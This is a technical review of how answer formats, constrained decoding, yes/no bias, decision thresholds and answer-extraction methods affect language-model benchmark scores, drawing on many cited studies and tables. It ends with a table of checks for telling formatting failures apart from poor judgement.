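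Banerjee and colleagues propose letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the answer, which appears between two marker symbols. They tested nine models on mathematics problems that require a formula as the answer. When the models were not prompted to reason, the mask changed accuracy by between −1 and +5 points. When they reasoned first, masking the answer raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points, partly because many unmasked formulas contained syntax errors. These results agree with the no-harm proof, since the mask lowered accuracy by at most 1 point when it did not restrict reasoning.

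### Masks on short labels

Nguyen and colleagues ran one test that closely resembles a forced yes/no question. Four small models had to classify film reviews with exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words left accuracy unchanged for three models and raised it from 94.6% to 94.8% for the fourth. The mask had little effect because the models were already returning those labels without it.

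Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when the prompt still asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Nguyen and colleagues see this as a sign that models still classify text largely as before when the usual word is unavailable. On a benchmark, however, a mismatch between prompt and mask can lower accuracy by more than most of the differences researchers want to measure.

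*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) counts individual answers that changed when a mask enforced a plain-text label. In the table, the first figure is the share of items where only the masked answer was correct, and the second is the share where only the free answer was correct.

| Model | FEVER, fact-checking | SST-5, sentiment | Banking77, 77 types of bank query |
|---|---|---|---|
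| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.13% / 0.19% | 0.00% / 0.00% | 1.66% / 11.59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.59% / 0.15% | 0.09% / 0.18% | 0.55% / 0.39% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.01% / 0.01% | 0.00% / 0.05% | 0.00% / 0.00% |

The 11.59% need not contradict the proof. Both versions used greedy decoding, under which the mask cannot change an answer that is already an allowed label. If the prompts matched, the scoring program must have accepted free answers whose wording the mask blocked. The smallest model probably departed from the exact names of the 77 categories most often, and the mask then led it to a different category.

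Even the exact spelling of a label can affect performance. Most models have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it. Hamilton and Mimno (2025), in *Lost in Space*, tested five ways of writing the allowed labels on four families of models and found that including the leading space improved performance by 5% to 10%. The differences were largest for small models. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000" but a mask forbids commas, so it writes "890000", which is valid but ten times too large.

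The opposing sides disagree less about short labels than their papers' titles suggest. Tam and colleagues found that JSON often helped classification, Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request for a format, and Nguyen and colleagues find almost no effect when the prompt and the mask match. None of them shows that a mask does much harm when the model would have returned one of the listed labels anyway. For questions that need several steps, Fan's results and those of Banerjee and colleagues both favour letting the model reason freely and then constraining the label.

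A mask does hide how often the model would have replied with something other than a label. An evaluator who runs the model can measure this by computing *Z* from the unmasked probabilities and recording it for each item. If the masked answer is "Yes" and *Z* is 0.99, the model would almost certainly have given a label without the mask, but if *Z* is 0.40, it would have given some other reply more often than not.

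## Yes/no questions: answer bias, thresholds and what the model encodes

A model restricted to "yes" and "no" returns whichever word is more probable, however small the difference. Each answer therefore shows only whether the probability of "yes" is above 50%, a threshold the evaluator usually did not choose. A model can give positive items a higher probability of "yes" than negative ones and still answer nearly all of them the same way, because almost every probability falls on one side of the threshold.

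### A threshold that nobody chose

Let *s* = log P(yes) − log P(no). Under greedy decoding, the model answers "yes" when *s* is above zero. If the prompt's wording adds the same amount *b* to every item's score, this is equivalent to moving the threshold from zero to −*b*. A lean towards "yes" can raise recall but not lower it, and it usually lowers precision because the additional "yes" answers fall on items with weaker evidence. A lean towards "no" does the reverse.

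In an invented example, the scores of positive items follow a bell curve centred on +1 and those of negative items follow one centred on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of adding a lean of one point. All columns except the last are for a balanced test.

| Lean | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | AUROC | F1 | F1 at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.92 | 84.1% | 51.5% |
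| Towards "yes" | 66.1% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 0.92 | 78.9% | 30.2% |
| Towards "no" | 95.6% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 0.92 | 65.7% | 58.7% |

AUROC is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. The leans towards "yes" and "no" reduce accuracy equally on the balanced test, but F1 is 13 points higher with the lean towards "yes". When only 10% of the items are positive, the lean towards "no" has the highest F1 of the three.

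Lipton and colleagues show that the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is never above 50%. A model with calibrated probabilities that uses the default threshold of 50% therefore usually gives too few "yes" answers to maximise F1. The last column is consistent with this, because scores calibrated for a balanced test overstate the chance of a positive when positives are rare.

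A classifier that guesses at random gets a higher expected F1 the more often it answers "yes". On 1,000 items of which 100 are positive, 100 random "yes" answers give an expected F1 of 10%, 500 give 16.7% and 1,000 give 18.2%. Expected accuracy falls from 82% to 10% over the same range because the classifier loses true negatives, which F1 does not count.

Lipton and colleagues saw this happen in a system that tags medical papers with 26,853 subject terms. When they set its thresholds to maximise macro F1, it assigned "Platypus" and several other rare terms to more than a third of the test documents. The system had almost no useful information about these terms, so the best strategy for each was to label nearly every document positive.

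### Which way models lean

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested whether five models do the same, using 37,975 question variants about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version named both options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

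In English, the direct yes/no question produced 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second option than the neutral question. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no" in English, whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish had no consistent direction.

The "disagree" question does not support this conclusion. The table counts how many answers to the 3,394 English questions are equivalent to the first option. A consistent model would have the same number in every column.

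| Model | First option, neutral question | "Yes" to the direct question | "No" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 1,390 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 734 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 1,605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 269 |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,476 |

The last column is below the first for every model, and below the middle one for all but GPT-4o, whereas a lean towards "no" would raise the last column and lower the middle one. Braun reports more "no" answers to the "disagree" question for four models because the paper compares them with how often each model chose the second option, although "no" to this question means the first option.

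Another explanation is that the neutral question always listed the same option first, and the models may have favoured it for its position. The results show that yes/no wording changes the answers a great deal, but they are weak evidence for a general lean towards "no".

A clearer way to detect a bias toward "yes" or "no" is to compare accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct with accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) makes this comparison for 29 models with 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably" and "might". For example, if someone will probably be at a party, it follows that they might be there, but not that they certainly will. The researchers turned off written reasoning where they could, so the results describe immediate answers. The table covers only questions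 without negation.

| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is correct | Accuracy when "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.7% | 98.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model and can differ within one model family. Hasan and colleagues score each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and one on questions whose correct answer is "no", with negated questions included. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and a coin flip scores 50%. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%.

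Some of the low scores come from ambiguous questions. Accuracy was 29% on questions that began "Does it not follow that", compared with 49% to 58% on the other negated forms. In English, answering "yes" to this question can mean that the conclusion does follow, but the answer key accepts only the opposite meaning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when a question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 17.5% of the time when it used "not correct" or "not valid". But leaving out all negated questions raises the number of models above 50% only from 9 to 10, so ambiguity does not explain most of the weak results.

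A model's bias toward "yes" or "no" can also reverse when the prompt changes. In *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) asked models whether invented sports statements were "implausible". The correct answers were split about evenly between "yes" and "no". BLOOM, a large open model of the time, answered "yes" to every question when the worked examples in the prompt also used negated words, but answered "no" 99.9% of the time when only the final question used one.

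Comparing scores within pairs of items removes a constant lean toward "yes" or "no", because the lean adds the same amount to both scores. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed, with only one of them acceptable in its context. Each of 17 models judged the two sentences separately with "yes" or "no", and was scored correct on a pair if *s* was higher for the acceptable sentence. Even so, the models, especially the larger ones, generally did better when they saw both sentences and chose one, so a constant lean was not the only weakness of the yes/no format.

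### When "no" means "correct"

A constant bias toward one answer leaves AUROC unchanged, but reversing the meaning of the answer words changes it. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions and then judge whether their own answers were correct. The models' judgements had an AUROC of about 0.79 when "yes" and "no" had their usual meanings. It fell to about 0.6 when "no" or "false" meant that an answer was correct.

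The researchers also examined the hidden state, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next word. Under the usual yes/no instruction, they fitted a readout, a weighted sum of these numbers that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They then applied it unchanged under the other instructions. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 14 combinations of model and question set.

| Instruction | Model's own verdict | Fixed readout | Readout fitted to this instruction | Corrected readout |
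|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.805 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.803 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.805 | 0.802 |

Reversed digit labels did much less harm than reversed words, perhaps because "no" and "false" already have meanings that conflict with the new ones. The fixed readout also became less reliable where a model applied the reversed meaning, which shows that the answer format can distort measurements of the hidden state too. The verdicts got worse mainly where a model did not apply the reversed meaning.

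To correct the readout, Jang and colleagues compared hidden states for the same item under different instructions. The differences were concentrated in a few directions, typically eight, which they removed from the readout. For this test, they found the directions without using any of the four instructions in the table. The corrected readout came close to one fitted to each instruction.

They also tested whether the models use this information. Pushing the hidden state along the readout's direction made the verdict "correct" more probable in all 14 combinations under the usual yes/no instruction, while pushing it in random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that some verdicts are wrong because the model fails to express a judgement it has already formed. The study covers binary judgements by fairly small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters in the main tests.

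### A gap that new answer words did not close

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a much larger gap between models' answers and what can be read from their hidden states. They used 80 items with stories that contradict common sense from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions. One story states, for example, that smoking prevents lung cancer. Nine models answered 35% to 53% of the yes/no questions correctly. A probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, recovered the causal direction at least 97% of the time for every model.

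To test whether the words "yes" and "no" caused the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same items with four answer formats. The probe's accuracy was about 97%. The reported gaps imply that the model was right on 19% of the items with "yes" or "no", 33% with "true" or "false", 29% with the Chinese equivalents of yes and no, and 38% when it chose between a lettered "yes" and a lettered "no". The gap was at least 59 points in every format, so the choice of answer words can't explain it.

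A bias toward one answer might explain this result. In the four-form test, the affirmative answer was correct for all 80 items, so accuracy equals the share of affirmative answers, and a model that always answered "no" would score zero. In the main test, where 38 of the correct answers were "yes" and 42 were "no", the same model answered "yes" 70% of the time and was right on half the items. Two other models answered "yes" to every item. Ding and Zhang do not report the AUROC of the "yes" probabilities, which would show whether a better threshold could have recovered the right answers.

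One of their attempted repairs suggests that it might have. They used a different wording of the question and applied Platt scaling, a standard method for recalibrating probabilities. This separated the two classes in the calibration data perfectly, but only by moving the threshold from 50% to about 0.2%. The researchers dismiss this result as an artefact of shifting the threshold, but shifting it is the right correction if the problem was a badly placed threshold.

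Ding and Zhang argue that the model encodes the answer but doesn't express it when asked a yes/no question. Their best evidence comes from a different question, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose between an arrow from the stated cause to the effect and an arrow in the opposite direction. It was right on 99% of the items. The right arrow was always option A, but a fixed preference for A is unlikely to explain the result, because the model had chosen A on only 38% of the items in the lettered yes/no form.

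They also removed the direction associated with cause and effect from the hidden state. On 30 pairs of commonsense questions, this erased 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for its reverse. Removing a random direction left that difference almost unchanged. The model therefore seems to use information about cause and effect when it processes such questions.

The opposing interpretation is that the probe finds information the model does not use to answer the yes/no question. Changing the hidden state along the same direction shifted yes/no accuracy by at most 2.5 points. In a stronger intervention, the researchers took 42 items the model had got wrong and replaced the whole hidden state with one from a similar commonsense item. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when the replacement came from a random item. But they replaced the state at the last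 layer, which determines the next word by itself, so the result is weak evidence of what the model had encoded about the original item.

The probe may also have learned something simpler than a causal judgement. Its training data paired questions about whether one thing causes another with reversed versions, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the labels were partly confounded with question format. On commonsense items, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already 99% accurate at layer 4 of 28, which is early for the model to have drawn a conclusion from a story. Probes trained on one wording averaged only 67% accuracy on other wordings.

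The researchers rely more on a stricter test, which uses six types of item to distinguish a direct cause from a shared cause or a mere correlation. Both the probe and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's yes/no answers were right every time on this test, so there was no gap between them. When the researchers trained the probe without two of the types, its accuracy on one of those two fell to 8%, while the model's answers stayed 100% correct.

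Some "no" answers may be defensible. If a story says that smoking prevents lung cancer, "no" is a natural answer when asked whether smoking causes it, even though the story links the two causally. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also answered "yes" to only 11% of the items when asked about a "real" cause, even after the researchers had given it its own correct choice of arrow, written as a sentence. Worked examples with written reasoning raised this to 79%. The model may have thought the question was about the real world until it saw the examples.

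The model identified the causal direction in a story almost perfectly when it chose between arrows, so its low yes/no scores are poor evidence that it can't do so. But the probe had a different and possibly easier task, so its 97% doesn't estimate how many yes/no questions the model would answer correctly in a better format.

### What the top label discards

An evaluator who records the probability of each answer, instead of only the most probable answer, can often avoid the fixed threshold without looking inside the model. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, as a detector of failures such as deception and sycophancy in other models' outputs. Keeping only the top label from Jev's multiple-choice and graded answers lowered AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 on average, while average F1 changed by less than 0.01.

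F1 hardly changed because it is calculated from a definite decision for each item. With two options, choosing the more probable label gives the same decisions as applying a 50% probability threshold. Some of Jev's questions had a third option, so small differences were possible.

AUROC also depends on the order of items that are given the same label. When every score is reduced to "yes" or "no", those items are tied, and AUROC equals the average of recall and the share of negative items labelled correctly. In the invented example without a lean, it falls from 0.92 to 0.84, although no decision changes. A similar loss in Guo and colleagues' results means that the top labels no longer contain the information needed to choose a different threshold, not that they were worse decisions.

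The two metrics can also point in opposite directions for the same set of probabilities, as three of the benchmarks show.

| Benchmark | Positive items | AUROC | F1 at a 50% threshold | F1 of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 46% | 0.95 | 9.5% | 62.7% |
| SycophancyEval, answers | 82% | 0.54 | 64.0% | 90.1% |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 70% | 0.23 | 83.2% | 82.6% |

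On Tensor Trust, where an attacker tries to talk a model into granting access, Jev ranked positive items above negative ones very well but almost never gave a positive item a probability above 50%. Fitting the threshold to labelled examples raised its F1 to 92.8%. On Open-Prompt-Injection, Jev ranked the items worse than chance but had a high F1, because most items were positive and it called most of them positive. Guo and colleagues found that the labels of these two benchmarks measure something other than the intended failure, so the AUROC values, which measure ranking, are weak evidence of Jev's ability.

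Replacing the 50% threshold with a fitted one raised the median F1 across 31 benchmarks from 70.6% to 82.2%. Fitting the threshold on ten labelled items per benchmark gave a median of 79.3%. Most of the gain came from benchmarks without validated labels. On the eight with validated labels, fitting a threshold lowered the median from 72.1% to 69.4%. Jev's probabilities were close to calibrated across all benchmarks combined but too high or too low on many individual ones, so a threshold that suits one benchmark may not suit another.

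Applying a threshold early lowers performance more when a scoring rule combines several answers. Guo and colleagues tried rules that turned each of Jev's answers into a "yes" or "no" before combining them. These rules had a lower AUROC than the best single direct question on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with a median loss of 0.137.

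## Reading a choice out of free text, and testing whether the judgement was wrong

Token probabilities show a model's choice directly only if the choice is the next word the model writes. If the model explains itself first, its answer may appear anywhere in several paragraphs, and a program has to find it. The program may miss the answer or record one that the model never gave.

### How automatic readers compare with people

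*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely automatic methods of reading a model's answer agree with human readers. It tested eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the 5,700 four-option questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test. Of the four prompts, one asked for the correct answer without specifying a format, one asked for reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter, one asked only for "Answer:" and a letter, and one included five solved examples.

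Four doctoral students then read 1,000 of the replies, 250 for each prompt. They recorded the letter each reply gave as its answer, or marked the reply as having no valid answer, without knowing the correct answer or which model had written it. All four read the same 200 replies and almost always agreed.

The researchers compared these readings with three automatic methods. The simplest searches the reply for 18 patterns, such as "correct answer is" followed by a letter, and takes the first match as the answer. xFinder uses small language models trained to extract answers from the reply, given the question and its options. The token-probability method adds "Answer:" to the prompt and takes the most probable next letter, without using the reply.

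The table gives agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Reader | No format requested | Reasoning, then a letter | Letter only | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search patterns | 0.907 | 0.843 | 0.979 | 0.973 |
| Token probabilities | 0.747 | – | 0.941 | 0.904 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 0.958 | 0.897 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
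| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.948 | 0.903 | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| Another person | 0.982 | 0.970 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

If the four letters were about equally common, the search patterns disagreed with people on roughly 12% of the replies with reasoning and 2% of those with only a letter, and the larger xFinder model disagreed with them on about 8% and 1%. A difference of 0.01 in the table is about two replies, so the results do not show which xFinder model is better.

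When the prompt requested no format, the answer indicated by the token probabilities differed from the written reply about a fifth of the time. Average accuracy over the whole test was still similar, at 58.3% by token probabilities and 59.7% by xFinder, because the disagreements partly cancelled out. The token-probability method records what the model would have answered immediately, which may differ from its answer after writing, so these disagreements are not misreadings.

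### When strict reading makes reasoning look harmful

The search patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the replies with reasoning, compared with 0.6% of the replies with only a letter. This difference is enough to change whether reasoning seems to help. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Redux for five of the eight models and the average of all eight.

| Model | Patterns, letter only | Patterns, reasoning first | xFinder, letter only | xFinder, reasoning first |
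|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.8% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.4% | 53.0% | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.1% | 37.7% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 44.9% |
| Average of all eight | 57.7% | 57.6% | 58.0% | 60.3% |

Reasoning lowered the accuracy of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B by between 4 and 6 points when the search patterns were used to extract answers, but made almost no difference when xFinder was used. On science and mathematics questions, reasoning raised average accuracy by 3.6 points when measured with xFinder, but by only 1.3 with the patterns. On humanities questions, reasoning produced no gain when measured with xFinder.

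Molfese and colleagues describe a trade-off between restricting the format, which makes answers easier to extract, and letting models write freely, which can improve their reasoning. But their reasoning prompt and letter-only prompt both asked for the same final line, "Answer:" and a letter, so the comparison shows the effect of room to reason more than the effect of a free format. Extracting answers from free text more accurately also removes part of the trade-off.

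The replies that the patterns missed were not a random sample. With reasoning, average accuracy is 57.6% if these replies count as errors (the conservative score) and 62.7% if they are left out (the valid-only score). xFinder gives 60.3%. If xFinder and the patterns gave the same result wherever the patterns found a letter, xFinder counted only about a third of the missed replies as correct, compared with 63% of the others.

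The method used to extract answers can also change which model ranks first. On OpenBookQA, a 500-question science test, eight models answered with no format requested. Qwen2.5 7B ranked fourth, with 77.0%, when search patterns extracted the answers, and first, with 85.2%, when xFinder did. A leaderboard based on the search patterns would have ranked this model partly on how it phrased its answers.

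The models in this study were small, and larger ones may follow instructions more closely. But in the 2026 tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, some models still returned malformed answers even when they only had to answer A or B.

### Extractors that answer the question themselves

The human readers found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 replies. The most common reason, in 23 cases, was that the reply contradicted itself. For example, one model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa".

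To test whether xFinder detects such conflicts, Molfese and colleagues had another language model replace the final answer in 1,000 replies with one that contradicted the reasoning. xFinder was trained to report when a reply has no valid answer, but the larger version did so for only 1.9% of these replies and the smaller one for 0.6%.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the scoring rule. Many benchmarks score the stated label, which makes "Africa" a wrong answer. Under the human readers' rule, which is like the one in the STRIDE study, it is an output failure. The reply alone does not show whether the model judged the question correctly but wrote the wrong letter, and someone who acted on the letter would be misled either way.

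A more serious fault is that an extractor can answer the question itself. The researchers gave xFinder texts that listed all four options and added that one was correct and easy to identify, without indicating which. On MMLU-Redux, the larger version still returned a letter for 58.9% of these texts, and 68.2% of those letters were correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the extractor had evidently answered many of the questions itself.

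The smaller version returned a letter for 96.9% of texts that contained only "The correct option is:" and the full list of options. It was right 23.1% of the time, so its choices were no better than guesses.

A capable extractor could therefore raise a weak model's score by supplying correct answers that the model did not give. This probably had little effect on the average MMLU-Redux scores, because switching from search patterns to xFinder raised them by at most 2.7 points, and some of that gain came from real answers that the patterns had missed. But replacing a small extractor with a stronger general-purpose model may increase this risk, even as it improves extraction from ordinary replies.

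One way to keep the extractor from answering the question itself is to hide the question from it. In M-GATE, the grammar test in 30 languages, Burkert and colleagues first check whether a reply begins with "yes" or "no". If it doesn't, they send only the reply to Claude Haiku 4.5 and ask whether it means yes or no. Haiku doesn't see the sentence under test, so it can't judge the grammar itself.

Fewer than 2% of replies needed this fallback. The researchers checked about 50 of them in each language, with a native-speaking linguist where one was available and machine translation otherwise, and found no misreadings. If the sample was representative, finding no errors in about 1,500 replies means the fallback's error rate across all languages is probably below 0.2%. For a single language, 50 replies without an error rule out only rates above about 6%. The check also didn't cover replies that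 the first parser had accepted, so it could not have found a reply that began with "no" and later gave the opposite answer.

In JMed48k, their test of Japanese medical licensing questions, Xun and colleagues extract answers with a fixed series of rules instead of a model. The rules accept the full text of an option, a letter in brackets and several Japanese phrases for "the answer is". A label counts only if it belongs to one of that question's options.

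Some of these rules correct errors unrelated to the model's judgement. Models trained on mathematics often write a final answer as `\boxed{3}`. Software that decodes the reply can mistake the first two characters for a backspace and leave `oxed{3}`, so the rules accept that too. But for questions with numerical answers, the program keeps only the digits, so it turns "9.0" into "90" and marks it wrong when the key is "9".

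### A readable label in the wrong format

A parser that accepts only a bare label can discard replies that a person would understand. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained four models towards a "Thinking" or a "Feeling" personality and tested whether this changed their decisions. In one task, the models had to classify a speaker's commitment to a claim as TRUE, FALSE or UNCERTAIN in each of 1,009 passages from the CommitmentBank collection. They had to reply with the label alone.

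The "Feeling" version of Llama 3.1 8B began 970 of its 1,009 replies with "UNCERTAIN", but only 77 replies followed the single-label format. The other 932 added an explanation, and all of them began with "UNCERTAIN". A strict parser would have discarded these 932 replies (92%), which would have lowered the share of "UNCERTAIN" answers from 96% to 49% (38 of 77).

Liu and colleagues accepted any reply that began with a label, so they kept these answers. Even under this more lenient rule, the model's accuracy was 16.8% on the 858 passages where human ratings gave a majority answer, compared with 33.2% for the original Llama and 55.5% for the "Thinking" version. The low score therefore came from the labels the model chose rather than from the program's failure to read them.

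It is less clear whether the habit of explaining influenced the choice of label. The original model added an explanation to 932 of its 970 "UNCERTAIN" answers and to none of its 39 others. Liu and colleagues looked at the 75 passages on which all three versions had returned a bare label. The original chose "UNCERTAIN" on 36 of them, the "Thinking" version on 27 and the "Feeling" version on 37. The original and the "Feeling" version were therefore almost level on these passages, compared with a gap of 17 points over all passages.

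Liu and colleagues conclude that this comparison does not identify formatting as the cause of the gap. Keeping only bare labels removes nearly all of the "Feeling" version's "UNCERTAIN" answers and none of its other answers, so the gap would shrink even if the format had no influence on the choice.

### Six checks on a low score

An evaluator who suspects that a low score reflects the model's output rather than its judgement can check by reading the replies, counting failures and rescoring shared items, using only the saved outputs. Other tests, such as asking for a forced guess, raising the token limit or changing the format, require new runs.

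| Check | Result that points to format or scoring | Result that points to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Read a sample of raw replies | People find correct answers that the program missed or misread | The program recorded what the replies say |
| Count verdicts, refusals and malformed answers separately | Failures are common, or much more common under one prompt | Nearly every reply is a verdict |
| Score only the items that every model answered | A gap between models shrinks or disappears | The gap remains |
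| Ask again for a forced guess | The guesses are well above chance | The guesses are close to chance |
| Raise the token limit | Replies now reach an answer, and accuracy rises | Accuracy stays the same |
| Change only the format | Accuracy changes by more than it does between identical runs | Accuracy stays low in every format |

The sample of raw replies should include some that the program accepted, because a misread answer looks the same as a correctly read one in the results. The people reading the sample should not know the correct answers, because knowing them could influence how they interpret an ambiguous reply.

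Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 pick the better of two responses, showing each pair in both orders, and it chose A only 4.5% of the time. This looks like a strong preference for the second position, but they attribute it to parsing, because 43% of the replies were malformed. That explanation works only if nearly all the malformed replies had chosen A, which would bring its share close to half. A person could check this in minutes by reading those replies. The figure is uncertain in any case, because the run stopped after 44 of 260 rows.

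On the medical passages, 1,000 calls to the same model produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed answers. Counting the refusals as malformed would have put the rate of format failures at 41.7%, nearly twice the 22.4% among the calls that the model did not refuse.

The malformed answers also made up 32.7% of replies to one set of prompts but 12.2% of replies to the reworded set. Sonnet often seemed to change its verdict when the question was reworded, but much of this disagreement came from replies that the parser could read under only one wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as evidence that the wording changed Sonnet's judgement.

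The counts need to reflect a reply's content as well as its syntax. In JMed48k, the GPT-5 models refused some questions by returning correctly formatted JSON with an empty list of answers and a note in Japanese that the figure was missing. A program that checked only the JSON formatting would have missed these refusals. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, several models answered "UNCLEAR" when asked to rate a text from 1 to 5, and the parser counted these abstentions as malformed.

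Rescoring models on the items they all answered can rule out missing answers as the reason their results differ. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the medical questions, Claude Opus 4.7 about 5% and Sonnet about a quarter, so the three models' results came from different sets of questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The estimated effect of rewording changed by at most 0.008 for each model, so the different sets of questions did not explain why the models differed.

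This check does not cover the questions that a model refused. Sonnet's verdicts under the two wordings could match on anywhere from 49% to 75% of the medical questions, depending on how it would have answered the ones it refused. Results on shared items are also misleading when the format of a reply depends on the label, as it did for the "Feeling" version of Llama.

Forced guesses show whether a model withheld answers it could have given. The guesses that Xun and colleagues obtained for JMed48k were barely better than chance, which suggests real uncertainty. The forced verdicts in Global-Liar were well above chance, so many of those abstentions hid a usable judgement. The follow-up prompt should ask for a choice and add no other information, unlike the one in the logic tests.

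A higher token limit matters most when the model writes before it answers. Molfese and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, and the human readers found 15 replies that had reached the limit without a clear answer. All 15 came from the two prompts that allowed long replies, where they made up a third of the invalid answers. A higher limit could have helped with these replies, but not with the conflicting answers.

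Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every model the same limit of 1,024 tokens. If they had given ordinary models a tighter limit than reasoning models, they could not have told whether a difference came from the model or the limit. They did not measure how much the limit mattered. If a higher limit changes nothing, as with GPT-4o-mini in Fan's tests, that rules out truncation but not other effects of the format.

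The most direct check is to change the answer format and nothing else in the prompt, as in the control for the tissue images. This check also needs a second run of the original prompt, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each wording twice, and one DeepSeek model gave the same 1-to-5 rating both times for only 63% of texts, even at temperature zero.

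On yes/no questions about factual accuracy, agreement between two wordings was on average 5.7 percentage points lower than agreement between two identical runs. For ratings from 1 to 5, the difference was 18.1 points, but it fell to 7.4 points when the researchers converted the ratings to "high" or "low". A two-label format can make a model look more stable because it does not record smaller changes in the model's judgement. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, which can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. Comparing answers item by item reveals those changes.

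The software around a model has to stay the same too. Claude Haiku repeated its rating of a text 99.8% of the time through a direct connection, but 68.4% of the time through an agent program that sent the texts in batches of fifty. A comparison that changed both the format and the connection could not separate their effects.

An error that is about equally common in every model also suggests a problem with the test. An earlier version of the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues included a prompt in which "no" meant that a statement was accurate. The scoring program compared answers to this prompt with answers to prompts in which "yes" meant accurate, so a model that answered both correctly appeared to contradict itself. The rate of apparent contradictions was nearly the same across models, which led the researchers to the faulty prompt.

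Unreadable answers cannot explain the low scores in M-GATE, because almost none of the replies remained unreadable. Many models that translate competently were still close to chance at detecting grammatical errors. Burkert and colleagues score this task with a correlation between the answers and the correct labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the best model reached 0.36. The choice of sentences partly explains the low scores, because a sentence was included only if at least two of five models had got it wrong.

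Readable answers do not prove that the models' judgement was poor. Their mistakes were mostly "no" answers to sentences that contained an error. The models may have failed to notice the errors, or they may have needed stronger evidence before answering "yes". Comparing the probabilities of "yes" for sentences with and without errors would help to distinguish the two explanations.
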